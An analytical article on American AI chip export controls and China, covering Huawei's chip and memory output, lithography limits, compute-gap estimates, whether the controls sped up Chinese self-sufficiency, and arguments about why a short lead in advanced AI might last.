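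Defects ruin a larger share of large chips, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. If defects were equally common per square millimetre, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors would work. The same calculation gives 18% for processors the size of those in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 35% for the smaller ones in the 950.

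This probably explains why Huawei planned for the 950 to do less arithmetic than the 910C it replaces. McGuire took the decline as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. The reduction was also a sensible response to that problem. Huawei had obtained many of the 910C's processors from TSMC by evading the controls, and it needed a design that SMIC could produce at a tolerable cost.

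SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It estimated that making millions of Ascend processors would take at most 20,000 of those, so the number of wafers is not the main limit on Huawei's output at present. Huawei is also building its own factories. SMIC aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month within about two years and 500,000 by 2030, but it would need a great deal of equipment that it has trouble buying.

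Chinese reports sometimes give a much larger figure. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao Mingyang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, puts SMIC's capacity at 1.12 million wafers a month. That figure covers all of SMIC's processes, most of them old, and is measured in eight-inch equivalents. Advanced chips are made on twelve-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so SemiAnalysis's 60,000 advanced wafers equal 135,000 eight-inch wafers, or about 12% of SMIC's total.

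### Memory

Memory is what limits Huawei in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate, its output this year consists of:

- 750,000 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can already make in volume;
- 430,000 older 910Cs with foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile that Huawei built up before the December 2024 controls;
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Analysts compare mixtures of chips by converting each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the 5.9 million that Nvidia is expected to ship come to 23 million. The 910C, which uses foreign memory, accounts for about 43% of Huawei's total. That is more than its share of the chips, because a 910C does more arithmetic than a 950. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make about 2% as much compute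 as Nvidia.

The stockpile should run out this year, and Huawei will then need Chinese suppliers to replace it. The most important is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. It has begun producing HBM3, the generation that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output was usable in late 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If CXMT could raise that share to four-fifths, it would make four times as much usable memory with the same machines.

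CXMT is also expanding, from about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to the forecast that Epoch AI relies on. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. This baseline is pessimistic about Huawei's output because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that need no HBM. Smuggling could raise the share to about 11%, but only if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion.

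### Lithography and the way around it

China is furthest behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would take longer still, because it requires a machine that runs reliably all day with few errors. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to chips on the market. China should be faster because it can copy a known solution, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines before 2030.

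Analysts largely agree that lithography equipment is a bottleneck for China's chip industry. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists it and memory as the hard bottlenecks. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines are the remaining bottleneck. China does better with other equipment. For example, the toolmaker NAURA sells machines for etching silicon and depositing thin layers on it.

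SMIC cannot make transistors smaller, so Huawei hopes to fit more of them in the same area by bonding one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China has long experience in chip packaging, and the controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. Huawei says its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, increased transistor density by 54%.

Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they give off far more heat and because both layers have to work, and a larger layer is more likely to have a defect. In the example with a 70% yield for phone processors, half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with about 1% of two-layer chips at 800 square millimetres. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, should also use stacked processors, made on a TSMC process far denser than SMIC's. Stacking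 may therefore help Huawei stay competitive without catching up with Nvidia.

### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese developers have never relied on domestic chips alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The rest comes from domestic chips and legal imports, including imports from before the rules tightened.

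IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, ServerNews reports. It expected about 65% of the 2027 total to be on American-designed chips. This is compatible with forecasts of domestic firms taking 90% of the market, because those forecasts cover new chips sold in China, while IFP also counts older, smuggled and rented ones.

The forecast predates the remote-access rule of November 2026. IFP expected China's rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, accounting for more than two-fifths of the increase in its total compute. If the rule only stops rented compute from growing, China would have a total of about 7 million H100-equivalents instead of 8.8 million, which is 1.5-fold growth rather than 1.9-fold.

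All these figures are uncertain, because there are no public records of smuggling and data centres seldom name their tenants. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at 2.8 million in April 2026 (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million).

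ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* revised the share of rented compute in November, from more than a third to about a fifth. It also estimated that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. That share is higher because rented chips sit in larger clusters than domestic ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

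### How large is the national gap?

Estimates of the American lead in compute range from 7-fold to more than 100-fold, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts the chips that have gone to each country since 2022, including those China makes itself, and finds that 72% of the world's AI compute went to the United States and about 10% to China. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast how much compute each country would add in 2026 if the United States banned all exports and nobody smuggled chips. A later IFP estimate, which David Feith cited in congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, compares American production in 2026 with Huawei's.

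| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute that has gone to each country since 2022 | 7-fold |
| IFP, autumn 2026 | Compute for training AI | 16-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Nvidia's output in 2026 and Huawei's | about 25-fold |
| IFP, October 2025 | Compute added in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 31-fold |
| IFP, cited in June 2026 | American production in 2026 and Huawei's | 43- to 111-fold |

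The best available estimate of the gap in compute that each country can use today is 7-fold to 16-fold. An estimate of 25-fold or more is better for the gap in what China could produce without foreign chips. A country's stock of chips gradually comes to resemble what it adds each year. If China lost its foreign sources, the gap would therefore drift from the figures at the top of the table towards those at the bottom, even as Chinese factories expanded.

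There are already signs of such a drift. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and Epoch AI found that this share had fallen over time. Comparing only Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other chip designers in both countries. China has others, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, but the United States has Google. Shipments of Google's AI chips through its partner Broadcom reached about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

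### Optimists and doubters

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* set out to rebut that claim with McGuire's help. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim by a Huawei executive that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Both companies have an interest in the answer, since Huang wants permission to sell in China and Huawei wants customers. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, was more careful in 2026. Asked how Huawei's technology compared with its rivals', she said the company had found "pretty good solutions" but that she did not know which company could move faster, according to the Los Angeles Times.

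Optimists have a better case that China will have enough compute to use AI widely, because it can run useful models for hundreds of millions of people even if it is far behind in total compute. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Global Times that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks. Xiang accepted that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters cost so much, but thought that China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap.

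McGuire's doubts concern the frontier, where companies need very large amounts of compute at once. He calculated in December 2025 that exporting 3 million H200s in a single year would give China more compute than its own industry could make annually until 2028 or 2029. He supports the controls, so he has a stake in the answer too, but the Chinese companies that need the chips broadly agree with him about the shortage. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said its model training will slow down. These statements deserve more weight than Huang's or McGuire's, because neither company gains much by telling investors that it is short of chips.

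CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, could improve faster than doubters expect. As more Chinese developers work on the chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, and they may share more about their models with Huawei than American developers would with a supplier. Better software would let Chinese developers get more out of chips they already own. Counts of H100-equivalents would not include this gain because they use theoretical speeds.

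### Which advantages last longest?

The American advantage in memory is shrinking fastest. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that this will fall to 11 times by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total compute of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. So most of China's progress in memory is offset by its growing disadvantage in chip performance, which depends on manufacturing processes that China cannot improve much without EUV.

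Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if China does very well in memory and expands its HBM wafer capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That would be 12–18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028. The gap in 2030 will depend on how much Nvidia grows between 2028 and 2030.

| Nvidia's growth in 2029 and 2030 | Huawei's 2030 output as a share of Nvidia's |
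|---|---|
| None | 12–18% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 5–8% |
| 2.1-fold a year, as forecast for 2026–28 | 3–4% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2–3% |

If Nvidia keeps up the pace forecast for 2026 to 2028, Huawei will end the decade with about the same share as it has now, even if Chinese memory production expands enormously. This closely resembles the scenario in which the frontier keeps advancing and the controls keep their value. Unless American growth slows sharply, China's share probably won't rise before 2030, contrary to what the sceptics assume.

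If Huawei has 4% of Nvidia's output in 2030 and then grows 50% faster than Nvidia every year, it would catch up in about 2038. To grow that much faster, it would probably need either Chinese EUV machines that work in mass production or stacked AI chips that SMIC can make with few failures.

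## Have the controls made China self-sufficient sooner than it would have been?

The controls have almost certainly made Chinese companies try harder to replace American chips. It is much less clear that China makes more chips than it would have without the controls, or that it will by the 2030s, and the sceptics' argument that the controls backfire depends on that extra output.

The answer also depends on which restrictions we suppose were never imposed. In 2019 TSMC made Huawei's first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, in Taiwan. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC the following year, well before the rules of October 2022. Without that cutoff, Huawei would probably still be designing chips for TSMC to make, and SMIC would not have its most important AI customer. China would be less self-sufficient, but Huawei would have better chips and compete more strongly with Nvidia.

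### A guaranteed market for Huawei

The controls may have sped up China's self-sufficiency by giving its chipmakers more customers. A new chipmaker's first products are worse than the market leader's and their software has more faults, so few companies choose them. Without customers, the chipmaker earns little money to improve the chips and never hears about many of the faults. The controls got Huawei past this problem by keeping the best chips of its main competitor, Nvidia, out of China. Nvidia once had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to its CEO, Jensen Huang. In 2025 it had about 55%.

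A commentary in Tech Policy Press says Huawei has benefited most from the controls and that its executives have openly acknowledged the part American policy played. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

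Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022, as defenders of the controls usually reply. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that supports the controls, notes that China set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and wrote domestic chips into its industrial plans from 2015. These policies show only what the government wanted. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance kept buying Nvidia's chips through eight years of this policy because the chips were better. The controls forced them to look elsewhere, which Beijing had been unable or unwilling to do.

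China's semiconductor fund illustrates how hard it is to separate the two influences. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article, argues that each American restriction taught Chinese planners not to rely on American supply. It reports that the fund raised $47.5 billion in its third round, in May 2024. The first round, in 2014, had raised about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, about 204 billion, an increase of 47%. The same growth would have brought the third round to about 300 billion yuan, but it raised 344 billion. On this crude extrapolation, the controls of 2022 account for roughly 44 billion yuan ($6 billion), or an eighth of the round. Their true share could be larger, because the second round came a few months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List and may have been partly a response to that.

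Supporters of the acceleration claim also point to Huawei's move away from TSMC, but this example is weaker than it looks because Huawei still depended on TSMC for its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that is critical of the controls, notes that Huawei shifted production to mainland China after the American restrictions and by 2022 was making the Ascend 910B, a slight improvement on the original. Huawei later used shell companies to deceive TSMC into making about 2 million processors for its Ascend chips, according to congressional testimony described by The Cipher Brief. Each 910C uses two processors, so this was enough for up to a million of them.

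### Customers alone do not make chips

Opponents of the acceleration claim argue that Chinese chipmakers are short of machines and memory, not customers. An early 2026 Asia Society essay makes this case against Paul Triolo, who is also at the Asia Society and, according to the essay, wants to return roughly to the pre-2022 rules. The essay accepts that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei but regards this as a success, because the companies had to use worse chips during a critical period. It estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and that the share of SMIC's chips that work is about a third of TSMC's.

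Prices support this view. After ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba placed bulk orders for Ascend chips in spring 2026, prices rose by about 20%, Jordamøn reports. With spare capacity, Huawei could have met the new orders by making more chips, but the extra demand mostly raised prices instead. Higher prices give Huawei and its suppliers more money to build factories, so the controls could still raise output later, but only as fast as those suppliers can get equipment.

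For now, the controls have clearly deprived China of more compute than they have caused it to make. Huawei's entire output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even if the controls were responsible for every chip Huawei makes, China would have had more compute this year without them as long as its companies had bought an extra 4% of Nvidia's output. They would almost certainly have bought far more. Counting the smaller Chinese chip designers would raise that threshold somewhat, but China is not near the point where the added domestic production offsets the lost imports.

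The claim that the controls sped up China's self-sufficiency is therefore worth taking seriously only for the 2030s, when the equipment controls would counteract any push toward self-sufficiency from the chip controls. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, told The Cipher Brief that this might be achievable for older components and packaging but was "not credible" for leading-edge chips, because China cannot build the most precise machines. James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, expects China to have a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually, and thinks enforcing the equipment controls is the most important way to stop it from outcompeting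 America's.

### Beijing turns down the H200

If the chip controls pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei, lifting them might bring the companies back. Washington tried this in December 2025, when it decided to allow exports of the H200 to China, but Beijing mostly kept the chips out.

Chinese customs officers were told to block H200s in January 2026, the month the new American licensing rule took effect, according to Jordamøn. The two governments also made incompatible demands, with Washington requiring the chips to stay in China and Beijing telling companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. In April, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling H200s to China.

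Beijing partly relented in the summer. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese processors first for inference. The Information first reported this, and CNA repeated it in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia made its first deliveries by late August but still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026).

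By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about one H100-equivalent each, the chips in Hong Kong equaled roughly two-thirds of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026 and 13% of China's total.

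Chinese companies still wanted American chips despite the controls, but Beijing was preventing them from acting on that demand. By the end of October, a server with eight Nvidia H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier, CNA reports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

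It is harder to say whether Beijing would have kept Nvidia out without the controls. It did not do so before 2022. Perhaps the controls convinced it that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Or perhaps it had no adequate substitute before 2022 and would have begun to protect Huawei as soon as Huawei could supply enough chips. Its rationing of H200s fits the second explanation quite well, because it allowed some in for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved inference for domestic firms. But a government that distrusted American supply and wanted to limit its exposure could have done the same.

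On either explanation, Washington cannot win back the Chinese market simply by offering to sell chips. A Chinese company that expects the next president or Congress to withdraw the offer will keep a domestic supplier even if it prefers Nvidia, and a government that wants to protect Huawei will limit imports however reliable they are. FDD argues that Beijing would treat any renewed access as temporary and use it to stockpile chips. The H200 episode supports the prediction about temporary access but not the one about stockpiling, since Beijing left the stockpile in Hong Kong.

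Beijing's diplomacy suggests that it does not think the controls help China. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the remote-access rule of November 2026, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that stopping further controls was "very important for China", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. This is only modest evidence against the claim that the controls have sped up China's self-sufficiency, because a government can object to losing compute today even if it expects its own industry to benefit in the end.

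### Selling chips and selling machines

Ben Thompson's plan to sell China chips but not chipmaking equipment assumes that imported chips take customers from Huawei. Whether they do depends on how scarce chips are. Suppose Chinese customers want 300 units of compute and Huawei can make only 100. If Nvidia sells them 150, they still want another 150, so Huawei can sell all 100. It loses sales only if imports exceed 200. Smaller imports still hurt Huawei by lowering the price it can charge and giving developers less reason to adapt their software to its chips.

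Now suppose Huawei's capacity grows to 250 while demand stays at 300. With the same 150 units of imports, Huawei would sell 150 units and have 100 units of idle capacity. So imports harm Chinese chipmakers least during a shortage, as in 2026, and most once they have plenty of capacity, when Beijing would have the strongest reason to keep imports out. The Asia Society essay adds that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese developers could free Huawei's scarce chips for export, which would help Huawei win customers abroad.

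Selling chipmaking equipment to China has the opposite effect, because Chinese chipmakers use it to produce their own chips. Each machine also makes chips for years, whereas a finished AI chip adds a fixed amount of compute that soon becomes outdated. Equipment imports do take customers from Chinese toolmakers, as Thompson accepts, but Chinese makers of lithography tools have few customers to lose.

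Foreign HBM competes with the products of China's memory makers, but Huawei cannot build its better AI chips without it. According to the Asia Society essay, Triolo has advocated lifting the controls on memory chips altogether. If that includes HBM, Huawei could make many more AI chips almost immediately, because memory is its main bottleneck in 2026. China would have more compute, but it would be less self-sufficient in memory because CXMT would have less reason to expand.

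### What happened to firms after earlier controls

The best evidence that export controls can cause innovation comes from a rule that predates the AI boom. In 2006 the US government drafted restrictions on 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, then dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, the difference between them after 2007 measures the rule's effect.

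| Outcome after 2007, relative to the comparison group | Change |
|---|---|
| Imports of the controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of the controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods | +361% |

The importers patented in many fields, while their Chinese suppliers patented mainly in fields related to the goods the US had restricted. The 361% increase looks large partly because few suppliers had patented in those fields before. The chance that a supplier applied for any such patent in a given year rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

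This is strong evidence that controls raise effort. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because the affected firms may have hired engineers from other firms, and China's total innovation would then have risen by less than theirs. Washington also chose which goods to drop partly based on their military uses and whether other countries sold them, so the comparison is not quite random. Patents also reflect attempts to solve a problem, which may not succeed. A firm that had to replace an American component in 2007 could still buy most of the machinery it needed from abroad, but SMIC cannot buy the machine it needs most.

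Restrictions can also discourage innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields compared with others, so American firms were bringing fewer inventions into the country. It also found that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, and suggests that those focused on the American market had less reason to innovate as that market shrank. That reason does not apply to Huawei, which now has most of its home market to itself.

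In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied both sides of the trade. They used supply-chain data to identify American firms whose Chinese customers the US government had added to the Entity List or similar lists, and compared these suppliers with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry.

The affected suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% more than expected in the 20 trading days after a listing, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value across 156 suppliers. This figure reflects what investors thought the firms had lost, including future profits, rather than lost sales. The suppliers' revenues later fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, and in the three years after a listing they did not find enough new customers to replace the Chinese ones.

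Another Asia Society essay, this one critical of the controls, cites the New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues to support its claim that the controls will "cripple" American makers of chipmaking equipment. An 8.6% fall in revenue is a real cost but hardly crippling, and SemiAnalysis found that the equipment makers replaced their lost Chinese sales within a few quarters. The study also covers firms in many industries and mostly predates the chip shortage, in which a supplier like Nvidia can sell whatever it makes. It found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, which is some evidence against Nathan Lambert's worry that lost Chinese sales will leave American firms with too little money for their next products. According to a footnote in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a separate study of thirty firms by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)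 found no harm to innovation.

The listed Chinese companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed more with domestic ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. The data count relationships, so they cannot show whether the new suppliers were as good. The companies also bought more from suppliers in countries allied with the United States, which made China less dependent on America but not self-sufficient. For example, they bought lithography machines from ASML for years, until the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

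*A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) shows how such substitution can make a sanction backfire. In the model, blocking a dominant supplier lets less productive firms enter the market. Unless nearly all existing and new suppliers cooperate, the sanction benefits foreign firms and harms domestic ones. This condition helps to explain why the case against the chip controls is stronger than the case against the equipment controls. Washington has the cooperation of the one Dutch company it needs for EUV machines, but the new suppliers of AI chips include Huawei, which will not cooperate.

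### The satellite precedent

CSIS has also warned that Chinese firms will replace controlled American parts with others, which would weaken the controls in the long run. This response is known as "designing out", and satellites are the standard example. In March 1999 a new US law moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list, so exporters needed arms licences even for many small components. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites advertised as free of these components, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. American manufacturers lost market share, and in 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to a more flexible list, though it kept the ban on exports to China.

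People still dispute how much of the loss the rules caused. Orders for commercial satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of 2000–01, and European manufacturers had been merging and improving anyway. Some satellites advertised as unrestricted also turned out to contain controlled American parts, which were harder to design out than the advertising suggested.

The case shows the risk of controls that only one country applies. European firms could already build a whole satellite and needed to replace only certain parts, and their governments did not join the restrictions. China, by contrast, has no second source of EUV machines. The closer parallel in chipmaking would be a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that replaces American components so that it can sell to China without Washington's permission. That becomes more likely if Washington directly restricts allied companies over their governments'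 objections.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Scarcity might also have led Chinese developers to find ways to use less compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but attributes DeepSeek's cheap, competitive model to better memory management and artificially generated training data.

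*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models and running them cheaply after the 2022 controls. It also finds that developers made more "forks" of language-model projects, which are copies of public code they can modify, around major American policy announcements. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The timing is consistent with a response to the controls but does not prove one, because Chinese companies were also releasing many popular open models in this period.

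Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, shows more precisely where such savings come from. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined its published code and found that Tencent had trained it on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls. Tencent used several techniques to get the most out of it:

- a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text;
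- a 16-bit number format that takes half as much memory as the usual 32 bits;
- software that splits the model and its training data across many chips.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has eroded the advantage the controls created. But Google introduced the number format and Microsoft wrote the software that splits the model, so American developers already had both. The H20 is also an American chip, which Tencent could buy legally at the time. The case shows that engineers can do a good deal to work around limits on the speed of individual chips, but not that scarcity gave China an advantage its rivals lacked.

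A new Chinese technique narrows the gap only until American developers adopt it. Suppose American developers have 1,000 units of compute and Chinese developers have 100. If a Chinese company finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, China's 100 units can do what previously took 200, and the effective gap shrinks from 10-fold to 5-fold. But DeepSeek publishes most of its methods, so American developers can soon use them too. Once they do, their 1,000 units can do what previously took 2,000, and the gap is 10-fold again. Leading American companies publish much less, so their discoveries may take longer to reach China.

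Some savings do not spread in this way because only the company with worse hardware needs them. When DeepSeek worked around the slow connections between its chips, it recovered performance that American developers with faster connections had never lost. Such methods narrow the practical gap, but they can at most offset the handicap. Rasser told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier", where developers need both. Efficient models also need chips to serve their users. According to the Asia Society essay that opposes Triolo, demand overwhelmed the servers of the Chinese developer Zhipu, which had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their previous daily level.

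Shared efficiency gains help the country that is behind in one respect. As Sanders points out, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, even though advancing the frontier takes more and more. Suppose an ability requires 150 units of compute. The United States has 1,000 units and can reach it, while China has 100 and cannot. If everyone's efficiency doubles, the requirement falls to 75 and China can reach it too, although the United States still has 10 times as much compute. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the time for which only the leader has a given ability, whether or not the controls hold.

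## Why would a lead of one or two years matter if AGI is near?

A temporary lead in AI could have lasting effects if the leading country used it to get further ahead, to gain a military advantage its rival could not undo, or to set rules that others kept following. A few months might be enough for a cyber operation, while setting the world's rules would probably take years. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly six or seven months behind the best American ones. Anthropic, which supports the export controls, wants a lead of at least twelve months.

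### Amodei's case for controls

The best-known argument that a short lead could last comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which he thought several American companies would certainly have. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might come out ahead because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses of AI. The world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, if China could not get the chips.

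Amodei admitted that a unipolar world might not last, but he thought the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI can help to make smarter AI.

Some of Amodei's assumptions have not held up well. The Institute for Progress estimates that China had the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s by autumn 2026, so the controls did not keep it from getting "millions of chips". He also thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, and these would be worth about $13 billion even at $20,000 each. But American companies have far more chips than he wrote about, and China's are spread across many owners.

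Barath Harithas thinks that the gap between American and Chinese compute matters more than the total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes an American strategy to reach AGI first, in which export controls hold down China's compute while industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad raise America's. He writes that strategic planners believe whoever reaches AGI first will begin a "hundred-year dynasty".

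Harithas sees a weakness in this strategy, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the best American developers. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but he thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, then the largest in the world, and might keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

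So far China's data centres have not kept up with the frontier. Huawei's data centre at Horinger is close to the frontier size when Harithas wrote, but Colossus 2 is now about 14 times as large. Beijing could match Colossus 2 only by giving a single developer a quarter of the country's compute, much of which is in scattered sites or in data centres abroad. Harithas expected combining scattered compute in this way to fail once a frontier model needed millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

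He worries more that China will surprise the United States. China came to lead in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines, and it might likewise find chip designs or algorithms for which the controls matter less. It could also hide its progress, and if the United States found out one or two years late, a lead of that length might already be gone.

Anthropic and Amodei have since become more specific. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, expects transformative AI by 2028 and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months by then. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked AI companies to slow down. It also asked Washington not to sell China AI chips or chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei urged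 democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", almost the same words Sullivan used for his aim in 2022. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated the call to maintain export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a stated concern about security.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei argues that a temporary lead could become a lasting one through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates.

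Suppose two countries each improve their AI by 1 unit a month, and the leader is six months, or 6 units, ahead. At a certain level of ability, AI starts doing enough of the research to triple the pace. The leader reaches that level six months before the follower and gains 18 units in that time, so the gap grows from 6 units to 18. From then on, both gain 3 units a month. The follower is still six months behind, but 18 units would have taken it a year and a half at the old pace. If the pace rose tenfold instead, the gap would be 60 units, or five years of progress at the old pace.

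The speed-up makes the lag more valuable without making it longer. The lag grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader, which a shortage of chips could cause. A follower whose pace only doubled would fall another unit behind every month. Parrack (2026) makes this argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* about the real gap, which he puts at nine to one. He argues that as AI improves, extra compute adds speed and manpower because it can run more AI researchers and experiments at once.

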